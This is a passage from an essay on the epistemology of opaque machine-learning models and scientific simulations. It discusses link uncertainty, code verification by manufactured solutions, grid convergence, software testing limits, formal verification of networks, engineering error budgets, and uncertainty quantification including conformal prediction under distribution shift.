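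Tuned simulations are the hardest case for Boge's later view. A tuned cloud coefficient may compensate for an error elsewhere, and modellers may not know where. To a small extent, then, they are like users of learned models in not knowing what the coefficient reflects in the data. But they do know what it was supposed to represent, which gives them somewhere to start looking.

### Toy models or fitted curves

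Sullivan has since tried to explain how people can learn about the world from a model so unlike it. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, she proposes that learned models work like toy models, which are extremely simple and leave out or distort most of reality. Schelling's board is a toy model in which moving house costs nothing and institutional racism does not exist. Sullivan finds similar distortions throughout the design and use of neural networks, although they are far from simple. The skin network, for example, takes only images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels.

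Not all her examples are convincing. She holds that the simplest kind of network, in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, treats its inputs as causally independent. Such a network does not represent one input as a cause of another, but it can compute outputs that depend on several inputs jointly. Boge and Grünke describe a small network that outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so neither input alone determines the output.

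A distorted model can still be informative if people know how to interpret it. Sullivan takes this idea from the philosopher James Nguyen, who compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with one whose colours are inverted. Anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both. Similarly, although Schelling's board always ends up divided, the right conclusion about a real city is that mild preferences make it susceptible to segregation.

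Boge argues that a network's internal parameters have ambiguous meanings or none. Sullivan replies that the parameters need not represent anything as long as people can interpret the model at a higher level, for instance by finding which features contributed most to its output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) describes a similar proposal by Timo Freiesleben and colleagues, who interpret the behaviour of the whole model rather than its individual weights. This reply seems reasonable, but with an inverted photograph we already know what to invert, whereas Sullivan concedes that people may not know how to interpret a particular network, and that opacity may matter in that case.

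In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) rejects the comparison with toy models. She argues that learned models are phenomenological models, as Termine and colleagues also classified them. In her view, they already have an empirical link to the world because developers fit them to data, but people don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns a model has found. She calls this mechanism uncertainty.

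Jensen's description fits the cases better. Schelling had a mechanism and needed evidence that it operated in real cities. Wang and Kosinski had a pattern that held in plenty of data, but no evidence of what produced it. Sullivan's term covers both situations, since she defines link uncertainty broadly enough to include missing evidence about causes, but using one term for both obscures the difference in what researchers have to look for.

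### Discovery without explanation

Scientists can also benefit from a network that explains nothing. Duede (2022) regards opacity as a concern for science, where explanation and understanding are central aims, but in later work he argues that critics often overlook what scientists use the networks for. If a network leads scientists to an idea that they then establish by other means, its opacity does not weaken their grounds for accepting the idea.

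In 2021, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind and several mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from geometric ones. They measured which geometric properties affected the prediction most and used these to guess a formula. The first guess had counterexamples, so the mathematicians corrected it and proved the new version. Anyone who checks the proof can accept the theorem without trusting the network.

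Few sciences have anything as decisive as a proof, but trials and laboratory experiments can also give independent grounds for believing what a model suggests. If doctors tested one of Deep Patient's correlations in a trial, the trial would provide the grounds for believing it. This does not help somebody who has to act on the network's output directly, such as a forecaster who has to warn of tomorrow's storm before anyone can independently confirm that it will arrive.

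### Simulations and learned methods in black hole imaging

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to observe black holes. The telescopes sample only a small part of the incoming signal, so very different images would fit the data. Astronomers use imaging programs that add general assumptions, such as smoothness. They trust the features that appear in the results of several programs. To interpret an image physically, they compare it with simulations of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. Doboszewski and Elder ask whether astronomers should also use opaque learned methods for this work.

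They found that the simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, already had the most worrying opacity. In 2022 the telescope's scientists tested these simulations against eleven observed properties of the black hole, including its size, its brightness and how quickly it varies. None of the standard models matched all eleven, though two matched everything except the variability. Six models with less common assumptions passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists ran them for longer.

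The scientists could not tell what had gone wrong. The models might lack some physics, the scientists might have measured or applied one of the constraints wrongly, or the numerical methods might predict the constrained quantity poorly. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque for this reason, meaning that modellers do not know which features account for a model's successes and failures. Humphreys, by contrast, was concerned with computations that nobody can follow.

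A learned method can inherit this problem. The imaging method PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how coarse and fine details go together in images of black holes. Its developers used it to produce an image of M87*, the black hole in the galaxy M87, about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO does not use a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder do not consider its learning method especially opaque. They worry instead about its training examples. Simulations match M87* fairly well, but if none of them is right about Sagittarius A*, PRIMO may fill gaps in an image of that black hole with the wrong details. For either black hole, Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on details finer than the telescopes can resolve.

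By contrast, they see little harm in the opacity of a network that searched for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope images. Astronomers trained the network on 1,488 asteroid trails that volunteers had marked. It found 2,487 more candidates, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. The astronomers already knew what an asteroid trail looks like, so there was little link uncertainty, and they could check each candidate without knowing how the network had found it.

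Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists can trust an opaque method if they train it on varied examples, keep track of its biases and test it where other methods have already given answers. For new territory, they also require agreement with independent methods. This makes a good case that opacity need not prevent justified belief, but it does not show that simulations and networks are opaque in the same way. Astronomers puzzled by Sagittarius A* can list the assumptions they might change, such as the temperature of the electrons or the tilt of the gas disc. The cosmologists whose networks failed on a different set of simulated galaxies had no such list of what the networks had learned. Boge therefore seems right that the two differ in kind, but the difference affects explanation and the repair of errors more than whether to believe a result that someone can check independently.

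### Link evidence and validation

Doboszewski and Elder interpret link uncertainty as difficulty in establishing a model's external validity, meaning whether it holds for the world outside the model. That sounds much like validation, which engineers carry out for a stated purpose. If the purpose is to explain, they need evidence that the dependencies in the model also operate in its target, so Sullivan's link evidence is a demanding form of validation. Comparing outputs with observations is not enough for this purpose, because Wang and Kosinski's network did well on such a test and still lacked the link that its developers claimed.

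Opacity makes this evidence harder to collect. Clark could study people's preferences about their neighbours because they appear in Schelling's rule. With a network, researchers must first find out which features it relies on. In a later paper, Sullivan agrees that these features matter, though she still thinks a network's inner details do not.

A learned weather model would do well by the standard Sullivan applied to the skin network, because meteorologists know that the model's inputs affect tomorrow's weather. But this is evidence about the atmosphere, and it doesn't answer Higgs's question of whether a particular network has learned those physical connections or only shortcuts.

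## Checking the program: code verification and its substitutes

A network that relies on a shortcut may be running exactly as its developers programmed it. But programs can also contain coding mistakes. If someone types a plus instead of a minus in the wind equation, a weather simulation may still produce plausible results. Code verification is the search for such mistakes. For simulations, it includes a test for which theory determines the passing result in advance.

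A program passes or fails according to how fast its errors shrink as the grid gets finer. For example, a program might estimate the slope of the curve $x^3$ at $x = 1$, where the exact answer is 3, by subtracting the curve's value at the grid point on the left from its value at the grid point on the right and dividing by the distance between the two points. With a grid spacing of 0.1 the result is 3.01, and with a spacing of 0.05 it is 3.0025, so halving the spacing divides the error by four. If a programmer mistakenly uses only the point itself and its left-hand neighbour, the results are 2.71 and 2.8525, so halving the spacing cuts the error only by about half.

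For a small enough spacing $h$, the error $E$ usually follows

$$E \approx C h^p,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. The correct formula has order 2 and the mistaken one has order 1. Mathematicians can work out $p$ for a numerical method before anyone runs the program.

### Choosing the answer first

To measure the error, a tester needs an exact solution, and most equations worth simulating have none that anybody can write down. The method of manufactured solutions avoids this problem by starting from the answer. Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, illustrates it with the equation

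$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\frac{\partial u}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} = 0.$$

The tester picks any convenient function, say $u = x^2 + y^2$. Its slopes are $2x$ and $2y$, and its second derivative in $x$ is 2, so the left-hand side comes to $4xy - 2$ instead of zero. The function does not solve the original equation, but it is an exact solution of

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\frac{\partial u}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} = 4xy - 2.$$

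The tester therefore adds $4xy - 2$ to the program as a source term, which acts much like a heater at every point, and sets the values at the edges to match $x^2 + y^2$. The program then computes $u$ on a grid. The tester compares the result with $x^2 + y^2$ and repeats the run on finer grids.

This function makes the algebra easy but would be a poor choice for testing many programs. Differences taken across both neighbours are exact for quadratics, so there would be no error to measure. A sine or an exponential works better. The chosen solution can be physically absurd, as Roache points out in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, because the test checks only the mathematics.

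Suppose the error is 0.004 on one grid and 0.001 on a grid with half the spacing. The observed order is

$$p = \log_2\frac{0.004}{0.001} = 2,$$

as a second-order method should show. If the error falls only to 0.002, the observed order is 1, and either the program contains a mistake or the grids are too coarse for the error to follow the formula. Still finer grids can help the tester to tell which. A wrong coefficient in the equation would have a more drastic effect. The program would converge on the solution of a different equation, and the error would stop falling.

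The Sandia National Laboratories report *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000) claimed that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. But Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan note in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* that it misses mistakes of the same order as the numerical method. If a coding mistake doubled both errors in the example, to 0.008 and 0.002, the observed order would still be 2.

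Kadowaki's more basic objection is that the program passes its test on an equation with an extra term, and testers have to infer that it also handles the original. Testers also need smooth functions, whereas people often turn to simulation because the phenomenon has shock waves or sharp cutoffs. Many cloud formulas in weather models contain switches, such as one that starts convection only when the air becomes unstable. Some researchers have extended the method to functions with jumps, but the grid must then follow each jump, which is manageable for a straight shock but probably hopeless for turbulent mixing.

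Kadowaki concludes that for complex simulations, mathematical tests alone cannot establish that a program solves its equations well across the whole range of use. This supports Winsberg's view that modellers cannot fully separate verification from validation. Kadowaki allows that better methods might change this, and he still thinks manufactured solutions are useful. They can catch a wrong sign in the wind equation, for example, even if they cannot check the cloud formulas.

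### When nobody knows the exact solution

A modeller with a finished simulation also wants to know how far its result is from the exact solution of its own equations. Richardson extrapolation estimates this from the trend across grids. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the results on a fine, a medium and a coarse grid, each with twice the spacing of the one before. If each result equals the unknown exact value $f_0$ plus an error $C h^p$, then subtracting neighbouring results removes $f_0$, and dividing the differences removes $C$:

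$$\frac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1} = 2^p, \qquad f_0 \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2^p - 1}.$$

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, applies these formulas to the pressure recovery of an inlet in supersonic flow. Pressure recovery is roughly the share of the incoming air's pressure that the inlet preserves. The three grids, from coarse to fine, gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The differences are 0.00676 and 0.00196, so $2^p$ is about 3.45 and the observed order is 1.79. The extrapolated value is 0.97130, and by that estimate the finest grid's result is about 0.0008 too low.

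The theoretical order was 2, and the tutorial suggests several likely causes for the shortfall, including shocks, uneven grids and the turbulence model. The assumption behind the extrapolation also fails near shocks, though the NPARC Alliance thinks the extrapolation still works for quantities computed from the whole flow. The value 0.97130 estimates the pressure the equations imply, which may differ from the pressure in a real inlet because numerical error is only one part of a simulation's total error.

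### More paths than anyone can test

Manufactured solutions and grid studies test a program on a few cases. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that no feasible set of tests can reveal how errors are distributed through a program of realistic size. They reason that each conditional instruction, such as "if the mass is below 10, skip to line 100", can double the number of paths through the program. With one such instruction in every ten lines, a program of $M$ lines has about $2^{M/10}$ paths, so 1,000 lines give $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Testing them all at one path per second would take about $10^{13}$ times the age of the universe. Most scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

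Symons and Horner put the practical limit at about 300 lines. (They equate $2^{30}$ paths with roughly $10^8$, but the figure is nearer $10^9$, which would take 34 years at their rate. Correcting this lowers the limit by a few dozen lines and leaves the argument intact.)

When scientists cannot examine everything, they usually examine a random sample. About a hundred readings may be enough to estimate how a thermometer's errors are distributed. Symons and Horner object that such statistics require errors to behave like random variables, which programming languages do not guarantee. A conditional can send two nearly identical inputs through different instructions, so correct results on one path are no evidence about the other.

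Mistakes are common. In later work, Horner and Symons report that four decades of studies agree on an average of one to two observable errors per hundred lines. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain one or two thousand. Hatton (1997), in *The T experiments*, concluded that errors greatly undermine the accuracy of scientific software even when its users think it is fine. Symons and Horner say that the large packages he examined gave results accurate to at most one significant digit. Weather simulations are also long programs, yet their forecasts are useful, so either most of their mistakes do little harm or modellers have unknowingly tuned other parts of the program to compensate.

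Several replies weaken the argument. Angius, in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts that nobody can test every path but denies that this sets software apart. Physicists cannot check every instance of a law either, and must infer the unobserved cases from the observed ones. Newman's complaint about poor software engineering, in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, also applies here.

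Some arithmetic supports Newman. Suppose programmers divide the 1,000 lines into ten modules with ten conditionals each, and the modules affect one another only through outputs that testers can check. Each module then has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths, so testers need about 10,000 runs instead of $10^{30}$. But the parts of a climate model constantly influence one another. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), Symons and Horner cite large climate simulators as an example of software that testers cannot break into short independent pieces, because each state depends on the whole history of the run.

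There are other ways to check a program besides testing it. In model checking, for example, a tool determines whether a system can reach any state that violates a stated requirement, often by analyzing huge groups of states together. Symons and Horner themselves report that engineers have used it to verify hardware circuits with at least $10^{50}$ states. They reply that no method works for every program, which is true but doesn't settle how many useful programs a method can handle.

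Conditionals also do not prevent people from estimating how often a program fails. Suppose testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the kind that users will meet, and the program gets all of them right. They can then be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one such case in a thousand, because a program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. This holds however many paths the program has. Symons and Horner object that long trial runs do not reveal errors on paths that were never taken. But most users need only a failure rate, not a list of every error. The more serious difficulties for them are that future cases may differ from the sample and that someone has to know the right answer to each case. A held-out test of a network has the same two limits.

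### No expected rate for a network

The program that runs a trained network is short and performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input. By Symons and Horner's count, this makes it look easy to test, but a unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative contains a conditional. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive units. One line of code produces all of them, and the weights determine which inputs lead to which combination, so a programmer can check that line thoroughly without learning much about the network.

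Training can also conceal mistakes in the surrounding code. Suppose a program swaps the eastward and northward winds in every training example. The network learns from the swapped values and may do well on test data that passed through the same program. The mistake becomes apparent only when somebody supplies the winds in the right order and the forecasts go wrong.

Developers would therefore like a counterpart to the test of observed order, but Jakeman and colleagues give three reasons why most networks lack one. First, outside some special classes of problem, no theory predicts how fast a network's error should fall. Second, a modeller can refine a simulation by halving the grid spacing, but there is no general procedure for refining a network by combining extra layers, wider layers and more data. Third, the error often levels off because training reaches weights that no small change would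 improve, even though much better weights may exist.

Suppose a developer doubles both the data and the width of the network, and the error falls from 0.004 to 0.0035. In a second-order simulation, the same drop after halving the grid spacing would be a warning, because theory predicts an error of 0.001. For the network, it could mean a coding mistake, an unlucky training run, noisy data or nothing unusual.

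Some learned models do have the necessary theory. Jakeman and colleagues mention Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function and its uncertainty from known points, and polynomial chaos expansions, which approximate a model's output by a sum of polynomials in its inputs. A computer can fit a sum of polynomials as well as the data allow, to within rounding error, so a poor result cannot be due to bad luck in training.

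### What the substitutes certify

The closest equivalent of a manufactured solution is a manufactured data set. Jakeman and colleagues recommend generating artificial data from a randomly chosen version of the model, training a new model on them and checking whether it recovers the original. For a network, developers would set the weights at random, record its outputs for many inputs and train a second network of the same design on them. They should compare predictions rather than weights, because different weights can compute the same function. Success shows that the training code can find a function of this kind when one exists, but not that the atmosphere behaves like such a function. Failure is harder to interpret than a wrong observed order, because correct code can also produce poor weights.

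Jakeman and colleagues also advise repeating the training with different random starting weights and different samples of data. If the test error is 0.010 in one run and 0.030 in another, luck matters, and the developer should not report only the better run. A narrow spread shows that luck matters little. But a program that swaps the winds will swap them in every run, so this check can miss mistakes in the code. Agreement between runs is also evidence about whether a prediction is right, which is a separate use of the same experiment.

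Another check is to plot the error against the amount of training data. Jakeman and colleagues suggest looking for the rate typical of random sampling, at which four times the data halves the error. If the error falls from 0.08 with 10,000 examples to 0.04 with 40,000, it should reach 0.02 with 160,000. If it stays near 0.035, more data of the same kind will probably not help, and the developer might try a larger network. The curve is useful for such decisions, but no theory justifies requiring networks in general to reach the sampling rate. Weather forecasters also have only one record of the atmosphere, which they cannot make four times longer.

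Scientists can test directly whether a network respects a known symmetry. Rotating an isolated molecule does not change its energy, so a network that predicts energies should give the same answer before and after the rotation. Any difference is an error, and developers can detect it without knowing the true energy. Passing the test does not show that the predictions are accurate, because a network that predicted zero for every molecule would also pass.

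Jakeman and colleagues want developers to repeat such checks on realistic benchmark problems as well as simple ones. They consider the usual single score on held-out data insufficient because it does not show how the error depends on the amount of data or the complexity of the model. Their advice would make a network's score much more informative, but it would not give developers an error that should approach zero at a known rate, as grid refinement does for modellers.

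### Proving a property

All these checks sample a network's behaviour. Formal verification aims to prove something about every input in a range. A very small network shows how. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two units and one output:

$$a = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad b = \max(0,\,1-2x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

Suppose the developer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. Over the whole range, $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, so $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two limits proves only that $y$ is at most 2. This bound is loose because $a$ and $b$ are never positive together. The verifier therefore splits the range at $x = 0.5$. On the left, $a$ is zero and $b$ is at most 1, while on the right, $b$ is zero and $a$ is at most 1. Together, the two cases prove that $y$ is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. Larger networks may need many more splits, so the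 number of combinations of units becomes a problem again.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 hidden units. One property was that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The proof covered every combination of inputs within stated limits.

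For networks that classify images, researchers usually prove the narrower claim that the network's label for one particular image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. By 2025, the leading tools could do this for some networks with millions of weights. The largest language models have many thousands of times more weights, and a global weather network takes in millions of numbers at once, so a proof about one image classifier falls far short of a general guarantee for either. The proof also doesn't show that the label is correct. If a network labels a melanoma harmless, the proof may establish only that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the photograph.

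### The missing specification

Symons and Horner define the verification problem as deciding whether software satisfies a specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. The factorial program discussed earlier has a complete specification, and so does the part of a simulation that solves equations. The equations determine the exact solution, and the theory of the numerical method determines how fast the program's output should approach it.

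A weather network's training code also has a specification, which is to adjust the weights so as to reduce the loss on the given data. Developers can use artificial data and repeated runs to help check that it does so. But code can meet this specification and still produce a network that fails in a record heatwave, because the specification covers only the training. Users want correct forecasts, but that requirement does not define the right output for a new atmospheric state in a form that anyone can check in advance. The symmetry tests and the formal proofs avoid this problem by checking a single property that can be stated exactly, but nobody has a list of such properties that would together ensure a good forecast.

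In *On the ontology of the computing process and the epistemology of the computed*, a reply to Symons and Horner's first paper, Primiero argues that every program's specification is incomplete, not just a network's, because designers can never foresee all the circumstances in which the program will run. He thinks machine learning makes the problem more pressing because it replaces deductive methods with statistical correlations. His point applies to the cloud formulas in a weather simulation, but people can still check the part of the simulation that solves equations, while a network trained on the weather record has no corresponding part.

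Developers can verify a network in much the usual sense if it imitates another program, because they can compare its outputs with that program's. The developers of the collision-avoidance networks trained them to replace a large table of recommended manoeuvres, so they can check the networks against the table. The ice-sheet network that Jakeman and colleagues describe learned from a simulation, so its developers can run the simulation for any thickness and friction to find out what the network should have computed. They may not have time to check many points this way, since people build such networks because the original simulation takes too long to run.

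## Stating the error: numerical error budgets and neural network uncertainty

A grid study estimates how far a simulation's result lies from the exact solution of its own equations. An engineer who relies on the result needs a margin that covers the other errors too. Numerical error comes from the grid, the time step and rounding. Input error comes from imperfect knowledge of the starting state and boundary conditions, and parameter error from coefficients that nobody knows exactly. Model-form error comes from differences between the equations and reality, such as a process the modeller left out. An error budget lists these errors and gives a size for each.

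### The engineers' formula

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard procedure for estimating model-form error by comparing a simulation with an experiment. Engineers know ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) as V&V 20. The vice-chairman of the committee that wrote it explains the reasoning in Freitas (2010), *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*. Let $S$ be the simulation's result, $D$ the measured value and $T$ the true value, which nobody knows. If $\delta_S$ and $\delta_D$ are the errors in the simulation and the measurement, the difference between the two results is

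$$E = S - D = (T + \delta_S) - (T + \delta_D) = \delta_S - \delta_D.$$

The true value cancels out. The simulation's error $\delta_S$ is the sum of its model-form, numerical and input errors, where the last includes errors in the coefficients. Rearranging gives

$$\delta_{\text{model}} = E - (\delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}} - \delta_D).$$

The engineer knows $E$ but not the three errors in brackets. She can, however, estimate a typical size for each, in the form of a standard deviation. She gets $u_{\text{num}}$ from grid refinement, $u_{\text{input}}$ by varying the inputs within plausible limits, and $u_D$ from what she knows about the instruments. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

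$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}.$$

Suppose a simulated heat exchanger transfers 105 kilowatts and the real one transfers 100, so that $E = 5$. If the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 kilowatts, then $u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$. The model-form error is then around 5 ± 3, so the equations probably overstate the heat transfer by 2 to 8 kilowatts.

Freitas attaches only "some unspecified degree of confidence" to this range, because the formula does not specify how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the engineer can double the margin to get a 95% range. Here that range runs from −1 to 11, which includes zero, so she cannot be confident that the equations are wrong.

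Each term in the budget has a named source, and engineers can reduce it separately. In this example, halving the numerical uncertainty with a finer grid would lower $u_{\text{val}}$ only from 3 to 2.87. Halving the measurement uncertainty instead would lower it to 2.45, and halving the input uncertainty as well would lower it to 1.73. If $E$ were still 5, the 95% range would then run from about 1.5 to 8.5, which would be good evidence that the equations are missing something. The worked example in ASME's standard, a finned-tube heat exchanger, gives a 95% range for one model and then for a second that also represents heat transfer across the joint between fin and tube.

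The procedure estimates the model's error for one quantity under one set of conditions. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) emphasises that the procedure does not produce a pass or a fail. Whether a prediction 5 kilowatts too high is acceptable depends on what the heat exchanger is for.

### Model-form error, the weakest term

Engineers estimate the other errors directly and treat what remains as model-form error. If they underestimate the error in their instruments, they will attribute some of that error to the equations. Freitas adds that engineers may choose not to separate out the input errors. The remainder then includes them, and the estimate applies only to that particular set of inputs.

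The estimate also depends on the conditions of the experiment. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, notes that engineers may intend to use a model in conditions outside those in which they tested it. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe model-form and parameter uncertainties as "traveling" because they go with the model from the test to its use. But an equation that is off by 5 kilowatts at one flow rate may be off by 20 at another, and the formula for $u_{\text{val}}$ does not predict the change.

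Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, list climate prediction and high-speed combustion among the problems where the lack of a suitable experiment often makes it impossible to calculate $u_{\text{val}}$. In many turbulence simulations, engineers also cannot separate the error in the equations from the error in solving them. The program computes the large eddies and uses a formula for the small ones. That formula depends on the grid spacing, so a finer grid changes the equations as well as the accuracy of their solution.

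Pereira and colleagues collected published simulations of flow past a circular cylinder, a standard test case. For a single flow condition, the computed drag coefficients ranged from 0.6 to 1.8, although experimenters can measure this drag to within about 1%. The more detailed types of simulation agreed no better than the cruder ones.

Pereira and colleagues propose first fixing the share of the turbulent energy that the formula handles and refining the grid until the result stops changing. Engineers then lower that share in steps and track how the result changes. As the share approaches zero, the program comes closer to solving the full equations of fluid motion, which physicists have good reason to trust. Engineers can therefore use theory to estimate part of the model-form error without an experiment. They cannot do this for processes that lack a fuller set of equations to approach, or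 for neural networks, which also lack one.

According to *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022), model errors dominate in computational chemistry and often do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so chemists cannot simply double a standard deviation to get a 95% range.

### Noise and ignorance in a network

Learned models have the same kinds of error as simulations, and Jakeman and colleagues list two more: sampling error, which arises because the training data are finite and often noisy, and optimisation error, which arises because training rarely finds the best weights. But machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into two broad kinds.

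Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that even a perfect model could not predict from the same inputs. For example, a weather network given only the average humidity over a wide area cannot predict whether a shower will hit a particular rain gauge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right relationship between inputs and outcome, and developers can reduce it with more data or a better model. Coveney and Highfield, who write mainly about simulations, use "epistemic" for systematic errors and "aleatoric" for random ones.

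A popular way to estimate both is a deep ensemble. Developers train several networks of the same design on the same data, from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a forecast $\mu_m$ and its own estimate $\sigma_m^2$ of the variance of the noise. With $M$ networks and an average forecast $\bar\mu$, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

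The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the disagreement between the networks, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks forecast 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C, and each estimates a noise standard deviation of 3 °C. The two terms are 9 and 2, so the total standard deviation is about 3.3 °C and a 95% interval is roughly 20 ± 6.5 °C.

Bayesian methods are another way to estimate the same quantities. Developers start with a probability distribution over all possible weights and use the training data to narrow it. They then draw many sets of weights from the narrowed distribution and compare the resulting forecasts. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, they switch off a random selection of units, make a forecast, and repeat this perhaps a hundred times to see how much the forecasts vary.

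Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that all such estimates are incomplete because they omit bias, the error that remains after averaging over many training runs and data sets. Suppose the right forecast for an unusual weather pattern is 25 °C, with noise of 1 °C, but every network in the ensemble forecasts about 20 °C because training smoothed the pattern away. The networks agree, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero. Their noise estimates, which training fits to the actual misses, rise to about $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$ °C. A developer reading these numbers would conclude that the weather is unpredictable here and that more data would not help, even though most of the error comes from the networks' 5 °C bias.

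Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data generated from a known curve, which wiggled sharply on the left, where there was almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, where the noise was large. A deep ensemble failed to follow the wiggles. On the left, it estimated substantial noise, and its members' predictions differed little. They also drew 20 fresh data sets from the same source and trained 10 networks on each. These networks' predictions varied more than the ensemble's, because the members of an ensemble all share one data set. The other methods they tested fell short in the same way.

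One reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), argues that people can trust such estimates locally if the model meets a calibration condition. But it also proves that such a model's spread cannot encode bias, so the main complaint still holds. The omission is serious because bias is a systematic error, which is what Coveney and Highfield mean by "epistemic". Jiménez and colleagues sensibly advise developers to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and to look for bias separately, using held-out data or experts in the field.

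### An interval with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids these difficulties because it does not require knowing where errors come from. It needs a trained model and some calibration cases, meaning cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training. Suppose a developer has 99 of them and wants intervals that contain the true temperature 90% of the time. She runs the network on all 99 and records the size of each error. If the 90th smallest is 2.4 °C, she adds ± 2.4 °C to every new forecast.

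The interval has a 90/100 probability of containing the true temperature if no two errors are equal and the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Together with the 99 old errors, the new one makes 100, and it is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true temperature exactly when the new error is no bigger than the 90th smallest of the old ones, which happens when it ranks between 1st and 90th among all 100.

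With $n$ calibration cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, the developer uses the error ranked $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The argument does not assume a particular network design, Gaussian errors or an accurate network. For an inaccurate network, the 90th error might be 9 °C. Intervals of ±9 °C would still cover 90% of cases, but few people would find them useful.

The guarantee concerns the average over all cases. Suppose the intervals cover 95% of ordinary days but only 45% of days with unusual weather. If nine days in ten are ordinary, overall coverage is

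$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%,$$

exactly as promised. If unusual days become half of the total, coverage falls to

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 45\% = 70\%,$$

even though neither the network nor its intervals have changed. Somebody who consults the forecast only in unusual weather had 45% coverage all along.

In the second calculation, the new days are no longer exchangeable with the calibration days, so the proof does not apply. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that statistical learning theory offers no guarantees under distribution shift either, so researchers have to find out by experiment how a model performs.

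### Coverage when conditions change

Most comparisons of uncertainty methods have used randomly held-out test cases, which are exchangeable with the rest of the data. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested what happens when they are not. They used 12 methods, including deep ensembles, Bayesian networks and several kinds of conformal prediction, to produce 95% intervals on seven engineering data sets. In the hardest tests, the models were trained on one set of conditions and made predictions for another. For instance, they learned the strength of concrete up to 28 days old and predicted it for older concrete, or learned a power station's output from the coolest three-quarters of hours and predicted it for the hottest quarter. In another test, a cheap air-quality sensor was calibrated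 before December and used through the winter.

In familiar conditions, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every data set. In the hardest tests, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%, against a target of 95%, for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Lawal and colleagues detected no consistent difference in how the methods ranked, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by choosing a better one. Careful tuning did not help either. Improvements on the original data predicted improvements under mild shifts but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe ones.

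The methods failed in different ways. Decision tree models give constant predictions beyond the range of their training data, and their intervals stopped widening there too. Deep ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but these were still far too narrow. Some Gaussian process intervals reached full coverage only because they grew to twice the range of the predicted quantity.

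One conformal method tries to correct for shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. If hardly any do, it returns an infinitely wide interval, which excludes no possible value. On the five data sets that required extrapolation, it did this 98% of the time. This seems right when the calibration data contain no relevant information, but a power station still has to plan for the heatwave. The method also cannot correct for a change in how inputs relate to the outcome, because it weights cases only by their inputs. In winter, for example, the air sensor's readings stayed mostly within their earlier range, but the same readings now corresponded to different amounts of carbon monoxide.

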